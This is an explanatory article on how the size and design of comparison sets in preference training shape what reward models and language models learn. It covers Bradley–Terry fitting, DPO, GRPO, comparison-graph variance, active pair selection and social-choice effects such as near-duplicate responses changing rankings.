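# How the size and design of comparison sets change what preference training learns

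## How comparisons become a training signal

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgements about responses to a prompt. A developer collects two or more responses, usually from the model itself, and asks a judge, either a person or another model, which one is better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the winner and less likely to produce responses like the loser. The competing responses are called candidates, and the comparison set for a prompt consists of its candidates and the pairs or lists in which the judge sees them.

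A preference judgment only records that one response was judged better than the alternatives shown. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preferred response need not be correct, and all the responses may be wrong. What the model learns therefore depends partly on what the alternatives were.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

People can order items more accurately by comparing them directly than by scoring each one, even though scores seem to carry more information and can be converted into an ordering. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site with 100 people each, and randomly assigned people to give numbers or to pick the larger of two. They then converted the numbers into orderings and counted mistakes. For distances between cities, direct comparisons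 were wrong 17% of the time and converted estimates 46%. For advertising taglines, where the only measure was disagreement between people, the rates were 29% and 31%. Comparison was faster and had the lower error in all seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting.

Each comparison yields only one bit. Shah and colleagues found that the error in the final estimates depends on the number of items and judgements in the same way for comparisons and numerical ratings. Comparisons therefore give more accurate estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for the smaller amount of information in each answer.

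Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the method into modern reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They made a similar observation, that people gave comparisons far more consistently than absolute scores, so they had people compare pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. With about 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. They also tried training on true numerical scores instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the scale of the rewards varied a lot, but neither method was consistently better on Atari.

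Evidence on AI judges is more mixed. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, had two models judge how comforting or challenging a piece of advice was. When the judges compared each candidate directly with a human reply, their preferences among candidates correlated at 0.71, against 0.36 when they scored each text separately. For general quality, though, separate scores were already fairly reliable. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a weakness in pairwise judging. When they rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, against 9% under absolute scoring. When two responses were equally good by construction, the judges gave them identical scores at least 84% of the time but declared a tie in fewer than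 8% of direct comparisons. Direct comparison removes the need to calibrate a scale, but it also magnifies small differences, including ones that should not count.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on verdicts, a developer has to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a score r and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ(r_A − r_B). If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the difference is 1, and A should win about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any prediction.

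Fitting the model means choosing scores that make the observed verdicts likely. For each comparison, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if A wins and 1.31 if B wins. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model had assigned to the result that did not happen, so an upset moves the scores more (0.73) than the expected win does (0.27).

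In chess each player has a separate score, but a language model can produce countless responses, so a separate score for each would be useless. Developers instead train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that sharing one function across all the data allows predictions about responses that no judge has seen.

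### From comparisons to behaviour

There are two main routes from here, and they place the comparison at different points.

The older one starts from judged pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the standard pipeline in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A developer fits a reward model to the pairs with the loss above, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, keeps the language model close to its starting point, the reference model, because the reward model is only reliable on responses like those it was trained on.

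Rafailov and colleagues then showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any reward r, the best model under that penalty takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability of the response under the model in training and π_ref its probability under the reference model. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The loss becomes

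loss = −log σ( β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)] ).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same Bradley–Terry loss but computes the score from the language model's own change in probability. If β = 0.1 and the model has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, the score gap is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. That gives a predicted win rate of only 53%, so the pair still affects training almost as strongly as it did at the start.

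The newer route needs no judged pairs at the moment of training. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in 2024. Reinforcement learning usually measures a response against a baseline, an estimate of how well the model does on that prompt. The earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network for the purpose, typically about as large as the language model. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024) the baseline is simply the average of a group. The model writes G responses to one prompt, something scores each of them, and the advantage of response i is

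A_i = (reward_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, and a negative one lowers it. Other terms in the objective limit the size of each update and how far the model drifts from the reference model.

In a group of four responses with rewards 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is 0.187. The advantages are 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. The second response is exactly average for its group, so it gives no training signal. If a response that earns 0.3 replaces the one that earned 0.9, the mean falls to 0.45 and the standard deviation to 0.112. The 0.6 response then has an advantage of 1.34, although its own reward hasn't changed. If all four responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the whole group gives no training signal. The denominator is also zero,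 so implementations commonly add a small constant to it, as *ReMaRL* (2026) does in a version for diffusion language models.

GRPO can use rewards from almost any source. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO throughout. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its training began with rules that check whether an answer is right and properly formatted, and a later stage added preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety. That later stage combines the two routes, since human or AI comparisons shape the reward model and GRPO then compares its scores within each group. The method is also used outside mathematics, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists writing and role-playing among the prompts.

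### What the developer chooses

A developer must also make several decisions that have little to do with who the judge is. One is how many candidates to compare, with a minimum of two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In GRPO the equivalent number is G, which was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 8 in the advice experiments of Kumar and colleagues. Changing G alters the training objective as well as the amount of noise in training.

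Developers also choose which candidates to compare. They can run every pair, draw pairs at random, or look for informative ones. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and sent people the pairs on which those models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than random choice. Developers can also filter the pairs before training. For their DPO data, Kumar and colleagues kept a pair only if one reply's approach was clearly closer than the other's to that of the human reference. Of 6,610 situations, 1,921 produced a usable pair.

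Preference data also varies in how often each pair of responses is compared, regardless of which one wins. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calls this the comparison distribution. It can shift unintentionally. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the longer ranking counts six times as much unless the developer corrects for it. Pairs from the same ranking also carry much of the same information. When the InstructGPT developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The usual remedy, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to keep all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and average their losses.

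Comparison formats also differ in whether the judge sees two responses or a whole list, and in whether the judge can call a tie. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and eight-point scales that force a choice.

The last step is to convert the results into numbers. Developers often record only which response was preferred, not how strongly. They can split a full ranking into pairs or use it whole with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as the result of repeatedly choosing the best remaining response. When judges have given ratings, a common method is to pair the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

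### Bias, variance and intransitivity

These choices can damage the learned preferences in three ways.

Variance is how much the results would differ if someone collected the judgements again in the same way and retrained, and it shrinks as the number of judgements grows. One source is a judge that gives different verdicts on the same two texts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The order of presentation varied between trials, so some of those flips may reflect position rather than chance.

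Bias is error that collecting more judgements does not remove. One of Yagubyan's two judges favoured the first-shown response in 21 of the 29 cases. If a developer always showed the same candidate first, a thousand more verdicts from that judge would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Even when the judge is not at fault, the comparison set can introduce bias if its mix of opponents favours one kind of response.

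Intransitivity is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A single score per candidate cannot represent this, because r_A would have to be higher than r_B, r_B higher than r_C, and r_C higher than r_A.

### Older work on the same choices

Psychologists and statisticians studied these problems long before language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item produces a noisy impression in the judge, who reports whichever impression is stronger. If the noise is bell-shaped, the resulting model is very close to Bradley–Terry. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two usually fit data almost equally well. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the Bradley–Terry formula by the end of the 1920s in a paper on rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and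 Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available.

The title of Bradley and Terry's paper began "Rank analysis of incomplete block designs", which places the work in the statistics of experiments. A block is a group of items tested together, such as the samples one taster can try in a sitting. In an incomplete design, no block holds every item, so the experimenter has to choose which items to test together. A sports league faces the same problem. A full round robin among n players takes n(n−1)/2 games, which is 45 for ten players and 4,950 for a hundred. Organisers of large events turned to shorter formats such as the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar records. Arpad Elo's 1978 book set out the rating method that chess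 still uses.

Both are now also used in AI judging. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) applies comparative ratings of this kind to research papers, with language models as the judges. Elo ratings change after every game, so the final numbers depend on the order of the results. The researchers therefore fixed the schedule of pairings in advance, but they still updated the ratings in the order the verdicts came back.

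## How the choice of pairs affects the error in learned scores

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, so every candidate has a true score and each verdict is an independent draw with the probability the model gives. The choice of pairs then affects how much noise remains in the learned scores after a given number of judgements, and the effect can be large. With unlimited data, any choice of pairs that links all the candidates together would lead to the same scores.

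### The comparison graph

The comparison graph is a network with a point for each candidate and a line between any two that the judge compared, weighted by how often the judge compared them. The graph has to be connected, meaning that a path of lines leads from any candidate to any other. If a judge compares A with B and C with D, but never compares a candidate from one pair with a candidate from the other, adding 100 to the scores of both A and B changes no prediction about the comparisons made. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data from such a design can determine how A ranks against C.

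Even on a connected graph, the best-fitting scores can be infinite, because raising the score of a candidate that wins all its comparisons always improves the fit. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, dating from 1957, for the scores to be finite: for every split of the candidates into two groups, each group must contain a candidate that has beaten one in the other. A penalty on large scores also keeps them finite.

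Ordinary preference data fall far short of this. With two responses to each prompt and one verdict per pair, the graph consists of thousands of separate lines, each joining two responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast this in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* with a public chatbot ranking that has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, about 26,000 for each model. A reward model can still learn from isolated pairs because it computes every score from shared features of the text, so a verdict on one pair also changes the scores of similar responses in other pairs. The classical theory is easiest to see when each candidate has a separate score, as in a comparison of ten responses to one prompt by a judge.

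### Why noise behaves like electrical resistance

If A beats B with probability p, one comparison between them carries information p(1−p) about the difference in their scores. Multiplying this by the number of times the judge compared them gives the pair's weight. The Laplacian matrix L collects the weights. It has one row and one column per candidate. Each diagonal entry is the sum of that candidate's weights, and each other entry is minus the weight of the pair, or zero if the two never met. With these weights, L is also the model's Fisher information matrix, the standard measure of how precisely data determine a set of unknowns. In large samples,

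variance of (r_A − r_B) ≈ (e_A − e_B)ᵀ L⁺ (e_A − e_B).

Here e_A is the column vector with a 1 in A's place and zeros elsewhere. L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of L, which has no ordinary inverse because adding the same amount to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

The same formula describes an electrical circuit, as Chen (2023) explains in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*. Each line of the graph represents a wire whose resistance is one divided by the line's weight. If one unit of current enters at A and leaves at B, the voltages v satisfy Lv = e_A − e_B. The voltage difference between A and B equals the expression above and is called the effective resistance between them.

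The variance of an estimated score difference follows the rules for combining resistors. If the only route from A to C runs through B, the variances of the A−B and B−C estimates add to give the variance of the A−C estimate, as resistances add in series. If two separate routes join A and C, each gives its own estimate of A−C. Combining these estimates reduces the variance in the same way that connecting resistors in parallel reduces resistance, because conductances add.

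### Ten candidates and 90 comparisons

Take ten equally good candidates and a budget of 90 comparisons. Every p is 0.5, so each comparison carries information 0.25.

In a chain, the judge compares the first candidate with the second, the second with the third, and so on. This gives nine pairs with ten comparisons each. Each line has a weight of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so its resistance is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4. The first and last candidates are nine steps apart, so the variance of the difference between their scores is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6.

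In a star, the judge compares one baseline with each of the other nine candidates, again ten times each. Any two of those nine are two steps apart, which gives 0.8.

If the judge compares all 45 pairs, each pair gets only two comparisons. The direct line between two candidates has a weight of 0.5, which alone would give a variance of 2. But the two are also connected by eight parallel two-step routes through the other candidates, each with a resistance of 4 and a conductance of 0.25. The total conductance is 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the variance is 0.4.

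| Design | Comparisons per line | Variance for a compared pair | Largest variance | Average over all 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.47 |
| Ring (chain with its ends joined) | 9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| Star | 10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| All pairs | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 1.9 for the ends of the chain, so an error of ordinary size could make one of two equal candidates look like an 87% favourite. With all pairs, the standard error is 0.63, and an error of that size would make the candidate look like a 65% favourite.

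The figures for compared pairs are identical because, for equally good candidates and a fixed budget, the variance averaged over the comparisons made is the same on every connected graph. A developer who checks accuracy only on pairs like those in the dataset will therefore miss the extra error of a chain, which is all in the pairs that the judge never compared.

The chain does worse relative to the other designs as the number of candidates grows. For d equally good candidates and n comparisons, the largest variance in the estimated difference between two scores is 4(d−1)²/n in a chain, 8(d−1)/n in a star and 4(d−1)/n with all pairs. With 100 candidates, this variance is 99 times as large in the chain as with all pairs, and twice as large in the star.

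### Bounds for any set of scores

Real candidates are not equally good, and nobody knows their scores in advance. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore studied the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimation method can achieve. They summed the squared errors of all d scores and allowed any scores within a fixed range. The best designs achieve a total proportional to d²/n, and all pairs and the star both match this up to a constant factor. For the chain and the ring, the worst-case total is between d³/n and d⁴/n, up to constant factors. The same bounds hold for a "barbell", in which the judge compares all pairs within each half of the candidates but only one pair across the halves.

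Their upper bound is proportional to d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian that weights each pair by its share of the comparisons. λ₂ is zero if the graph is disconnected and small if the graph has a bottleneck, like the single line in the barbell. When Shah and colleagues measured error only on the pairs compared, the bound was proportional to d/n on every connected graph, matching the constant column in the table. They also let the judge pick the best of several items instead of two. If the number shown is small, this changes the constants but not the dependence on d and n.

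Comparing all pairs may be impractical when there are many candidates. When only a few comparisons are possible, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph in which each candidate has only a few opponents but no large group is linked to the rest by only a few comparisons. Random pairing does nearly as well. According to Fang and colleagues, if each pair is compared with the same probability, that probability need only be of the order of (log d)/d for every score to become accurate as the number of candidates, d, grows. A random graph also becomes connected at roughly this probability. For 100 candidates, that is about five opponents each, ignoring constants.

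Later work sharpened these results. Because λ₂ is one number for the whole graph, bounds based on it often overstate the error for particular pairs. Chen showed that with enough data the error in each score difference follows that pair's effective resistance, apart from smaller terms and a factor that depends on how unequal the compared candidates are. Bong and Rinaldo dropped the assumption of a known limit on the range of scores by using the Fisher information, which depends on both the graph and the score gaps. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, bounded the largest error in any single score. Their bound grows exponentially with the largest score gap between candidates that were compared, so a wide range of scores need not be a problem if the compared candidates have similar scores.

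### Matching candidates of similar strength

The score gap between two responses affects the error through the factor p(1−p). This factor is 0.25 between equals, 0.20 at a gap of 1, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and about 0.045 at a gap of 3, where the favourite wins 95% of the time. A judge would have to compare a pair with a gap of 3 five or six times to learn as much about their score difference as from one comparison between equals. In the star above, if the baseline were 3 points worse than the nine outer candidates, the variance between two of those candidates would rise from 0.8 to 4.4, which is higher than the variance between the ends of the chain. Pairing the best response in a pool with each of the others also creates a star, with the strongest response at its centre.

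The Swiss system gains information by pairing candidates with similar scores, and the gain depends on how spread out the field is. If all the candidates lie within one point of each other, random pairing already yields at least 79% of the maximum information, so matching can add little. Matching can add a lot in a wide field, but pairing only immediate neighbours would link the candidates in a chain, which makes distant candidates hard to compare. Chen studied d candidates arranged in a line, each compared only with those within r places. Once r is around the square root of d, or about ten places in a field of 100, the difference between distant candidates is nearly as easy to estimate as the difference between close ones.

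Matching also requires knowing roughly who is equal to whom, so the organiser has to choose pairs adaptively, using the results so far. In education, a method called adaptive comparative judgement has examiners compare pairs of essays while software picks new pairs whose current scores are close. Early studies reported very high values of a reliability coefficient, which estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences in quality. Tom Bramley (2015), in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, used simulations to show that adaptive pairing inflates this coefficient, and that even random verdicts can look reliable. Suppose examiners compare two equally good essays early on and one wins by luck. The software moves their scores apart and then pairs them with different opponents. The two are rarely compared again, so little corrects the gap, and it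 raises the coefficient as if it were a real difference in quality.

In *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2020) responded with a better selection rule that accounts for how uncertain the current scores are. In their simulations, it gave smaller standard errors than random pairing but ranked items about as accurately, and they still advised caution with the usual coefficient. A developer who pairs adaptively can avoid the problem by setting aside some randomly chosen pairs and measuring accuracy on those.

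### Choosing pairs for a reward model

A reward model usually learns most from comparing responses whose scores differ. Its last layer typically computes a score as a weighted sum of a response's features. If x is the difference between two responses' features and p is the probability that the first is preferred, comparing them contributes p(1−p)xxᵀ to the information about the weights. Two near-identical responses have a p close to 0.5, where p(1−p) is largest, but their x is close to zero, so comparing them teaches the model almost nothing.

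With a single feature, the information a comparison gives about the feature's weight is proportional to p(1−p) times the square of the score gap, where p is the probability that the better response wins. This information is greatest at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A gap of 0.5 gives less than a seventh as much. So if the responses to a prompt are all close in quality, the developer should look for larger differences, which is the opposite of Swiss pairing.

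With many features, the developer also needs pairs that differ in different ways. Optimal design theory offers several ways to summarise the information matrix as a single number to optimise. D-optimal design maximises the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the region of plausible weights as a whole. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the weights' variances, and G-optimal design minimises the variance of predictions. All three depend on p, which depends on the scores the developer is trying to learn, so in practice the developer uses the current model's estimates and updates them after each batch.

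Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts, used the rule to choose between 125 and 1,000 pairs, and retrained the reward model. An existing reward model replaced human annotators. They measured how well the learned scores ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good the top-scoring response was. D-optimal selection outperformed the other rules, including pure matching, which chooses the pairs closest to 50:50. It also varied less between runs, and it did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. In a two-dimensional illustration, the D-optimal rule often compared many points with one common anchor, so the comparisons formed something like a set of small stars.

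These results are more encouraging than those from an early attempt by Christiano and colleagues, where selecting pairs by disagreement sometimes did worse than choosing them at random. But the selection rules need informative features, and the simulated annotators were probably more consistent than people would be. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) adds that such designs often rely on approximations that hold only near the current reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a new design objective, with a guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the problem's difficulty. Its practical method is a separate greedy rule that chooses pairs by a new measure of uncertainty.

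A design that gives an accurate reward model need not give the best language model, because some errors in the scores hardly affect what the trained model writes. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address this for DPO. They assume that developers can generate responses cheaply, must pay for labels, and want to choose all the pairs before sending them out. Their criterion is

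trace(I Σ⁺).

Σ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction in which the model's parameters could change, and I measures how much a change in that direction alters the model's behaviour. The trace is large when the pairs give little information about directions that strongly affect behaviour. Up to constants, the trace divided by the number of labels is both an upper and a lower bound on how far DPO falls short of the best achievable model. The ideal choice of pairs depends on that best model, which is unknown, but the starting model can be used instead if the two are close enough.

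In simulations with 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, this design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with an earlier optimal design and by 58–61% compared with an active-learning method restricted to one batch. The intuitive approach of comparing the responses that the starting model is most likely to write did worse than choosing pairs uniformly at random. Han and colleagues then trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. For each of 175 prompts, they generated eight responses and chose one pair to label. Training on their pairs gave higher rewards than training on arbitrary pairs, for the same drift from the starting model.

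They also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's preference data, with GPT-4.1 as the final judge, and the model trained on their selection again won more often than one trained on an arbitrary selection. This is weaker evidence about pairing, because the method could only choose which 50% or 60% of about 160,000 existing pairs to keep, and could not form new pairs from a pool of responses. All the models were far smaller than current commercial ones.

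### Comparing responses to different prompts

Developers almost always compare two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model does not require this when the reward model works from features, and Sun and colleagues argue that same-prompt comparisons can be wasteful. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt tend to be close in quality, so annotators often pick the wrong one. In one of their examples, with normally distributed quality and a moderately good annotator, only 67% of labels are correct. Doubling the spread in quality raises this to 78%. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which should make the labels more accurate.

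Sun and colleagues compared reward models trained on pairs from the same prompt with ones trained on pairs from different prompts, using 40,000 labels per run, six language models and two Anthropic datasets. The models trained on pairs from different prompts picked better responses. To find out why, the researchers scored ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. Comparing across prompts helped a great deal with the middle-ranked pairs, where same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, but it made little difference with the best-and-worst pairs. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps much like those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary preference data may have too little contrast as well. Developers can't simply switch to best-and-worst pairs, because they would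 already need a reward model to find them.

Shen and colleagues later found that comparing responses to different prompts made all eight of their selection rules more efficient. The 50:50 rule improved the most, probably because evenly matched responses still differ in their features when they answer different prompts.

Both experiments used reward models as annotators, which matters more than usual here because same-prompt data let the zero point of the scores vary from one prompt to the next. If the annotating model learned from such data, part of the difference between its scores for a poem and a tax answer is arbitrary. People can try to make the comparison, but they may find it strange, and their choice may partly reflect which question they liked better. Pairs that mix prompts are also unsuitable for standard DPO, because its loss relies on canceling a prompt-dependent term, which is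 possible only when both responses answer the same prompt.

### Responses that share a beginning

A developer can also change how the candidates relate to one another before anyone compares them. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated responses as a tree, so that several begin with the same text and then branch. They compared this with the usual method of writing each response independently, which they call "chain-based" (unrelated to the chain of comparisons above). In both cases they drew the pairs to label at random.

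The theory also follows uncertainty along paths between responses, where some links come from comparisons and others from similarities the model learned in pretraining. The theory predicts that trees do better when the task is very diverse and labels are scarce, that independent responses do better in one other regime, and that the two perform about equally elsewhere.

Qiu and colleagues collected about 20,000 labelled pairs per task under each method, trained reward models on them, and used the reward models to fine-tune 7-billion-parameter language models. The models trained with tree-based data won 74% of comparisons against the baseline in conversation, 63% in school mathematics and 58% in dialogue summaries, an average of 65%. Annotators would also read about a fifth less text if they skipped the shared beginnings.

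The 65% can't be attributed to the graph alone, because branching also changed the responses themselves. GPT-4, which labeled the pairs, was given the shared beginning as context and compared only the remainders, which may have made the labels cleaner. GPT-4 also judged the final models, so any bias it has toward particular kinds of text could have affected both the training data and the test.

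## How comparison frequency biases the ranking when people disagree

Responses often have no single true score that determines every verdict apart from random noise, although the previous section assumed they do. Some people want a short answer and others a thorough one. A dataset can also mix criteria. Anthropic's preference data, for example, combine comparisons that reward helpfulness with comparisons that reward refusing harmful requests. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was.

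With hidden context, comparison frequencies affect more than the amount of noise. They help determine which response ends up with the highest score.

### What the training loss fits

In a dataset with many verdicts on every pair of responses, the first response in each pair wins some share of the verdicts. Pukdee and colleagues call the full set of these shares the conditional preference distribution. The comparison distribution instead describes how often each pair is compared.

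If the first response in a pair wins a share p of the verdicts and the model predicts q, the average loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p), the entropy, depends only on how divided the judges are, so training can't reduce it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the observed share and is zero when they match. Averaging over all pairs gives Pukdee and colleagues' result:

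training loss = constant + Σ (pair's share of comparisons) × KL(observed ‖ predicted).

Bradley–Terry training therefore finds the closest fit to the observed preferences, with each pair weighted by how often the judges compared it. The weights matter when no set of scores matches every pair exactly, because errors on rarely compared pairs add little to the loss.

An exact match requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, because the log of the odds is the difference between two scores. Pukdee and colleagues also show that an exact fit exists if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. The score of a response is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are its probabilities of appearing as the chosen and the rejected response. If p₊ is three times p₋, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

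A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write every chosen response and a weak model write every rejected one. The fit is then exact, but it describes the difference between the two models rather than anyone's judgement. When a judge compares two responses from the same model, whether a response is chosen usually depends on what it is paired with, since a mediocre response is chosen only if the other is worse. An exact fit may still exist, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that whenever one does, some procedure with independent draws would have produced the same preferences.

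### Three responses and two groups of people

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A > B > C, the other 40% rank them B > C > A, and everyone judges by their own ranking. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, while B always beats C. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit all three rates, because it multiplies the odds that A beats B by the odds that B beats C to get the odds that A beats C. Since B always beats C, A would have to beat C every time too, but 40% of people prefer C to A.

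If the developer asks people only about A and B, A gets the higher score. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the win totals are

A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2  
B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4  
C: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

and B leads. Fitting the model to these frequencies gives scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
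| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the winner of the A–B pair wrong because this reduces its errors on the other two pairs. Including C changes which response ranks first, even though everyone agrees that C is worse than B. If the judges make more than half of their comparisons between A and B, and split the rest equally between the other two pairs, A ranks first again. Collecting more verdicts in the same proportions would not change the order.

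### Borda scores and irrelevant alternatives

Dividing each win total in this example by the number of opponents gives a Borda score, which is a candidate's average win rate over all the alternatives. Under the voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, the candidate with the highest score wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in this order if each pair is equally likely to be compared and every response can have any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate, since otherwise a small change in its score would reduce the loss. The paper traces this identity to Zermelo's work on chess ratings. All responses face the same mix of opponents, and against a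 fixed mix a higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores must be in the same order as the observed averages.

Halpern and colleagues' version also covers unequal frequencies if the two responses in each pair are independent draws from one distribution. A response's Borda score is then its chance of beating a random draw from that distribution. For the three responses above, A leads if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and B leads if C makes up more. When a language model writes the candidates, C's share depends on how often the model produces it, so a model that often writes C can put B ahead of A even if people's opinions of A and B never change.

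*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, as voting theorists have long known, that Borda's rule can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. A is a Condorcet winner here, since 60% of people prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a name to the condition that the example violates. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how its members rank A against B. Luce's similar axiom, from which he derived the Bradley–Terry formula, concerns the choices of a single judge. Everyone in the example satisfies that kind of consistency, because each person's verdict on A and B is the same with or without C. The violation comes from combining their verdicts into one scale. (A judge whose own verdict changes when C comes into view is a separate problem.)

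Violating Arrow's condition is not enough reason to reject a method. Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent group ranking and respects unanimous preferences must either violate the condition or let one person dictate the result. Developers can still change which violations occur. Halpern and colleagues note that many pipelines replace divided verdicts with the majority's choice before training. This turns Borda's rule into Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each response wins. A wins two, B one and C none, so this apparent data cleaning puts A back in first place.

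Reward models can even rank a response below one that everyone considers worse, because they compute all scores from shared features. If each response has its own independent score and all pairs are compared equally often, a response that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that this can fail when the score is a weighted sum of features. The same weights have to fit every comparison, so if most comparisons favour some feature of the worse response, the model can score that response higher.

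### Near-copies

If we add two paraphrases of C to the set and people compare all pairs equally often, A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B's average win rate rises from 70% to 85% because it now has three opponents that it always beats.

| Comparison set | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| A, B, C | 60% | 70% | 42% |
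| A, B and three versions of C | 60% | 85% | 25% |

The fitted model now predicts that B will beat A in three out of four comparisons, although 60% of people still prefer A. Copying A has the opposite effect. With four versions of A and one each of B and C, A leads B by 54% to 52%.

Near-copies are common in preference data because the candidates for a prompt usually come from a language model, which tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Developers can find and merge exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

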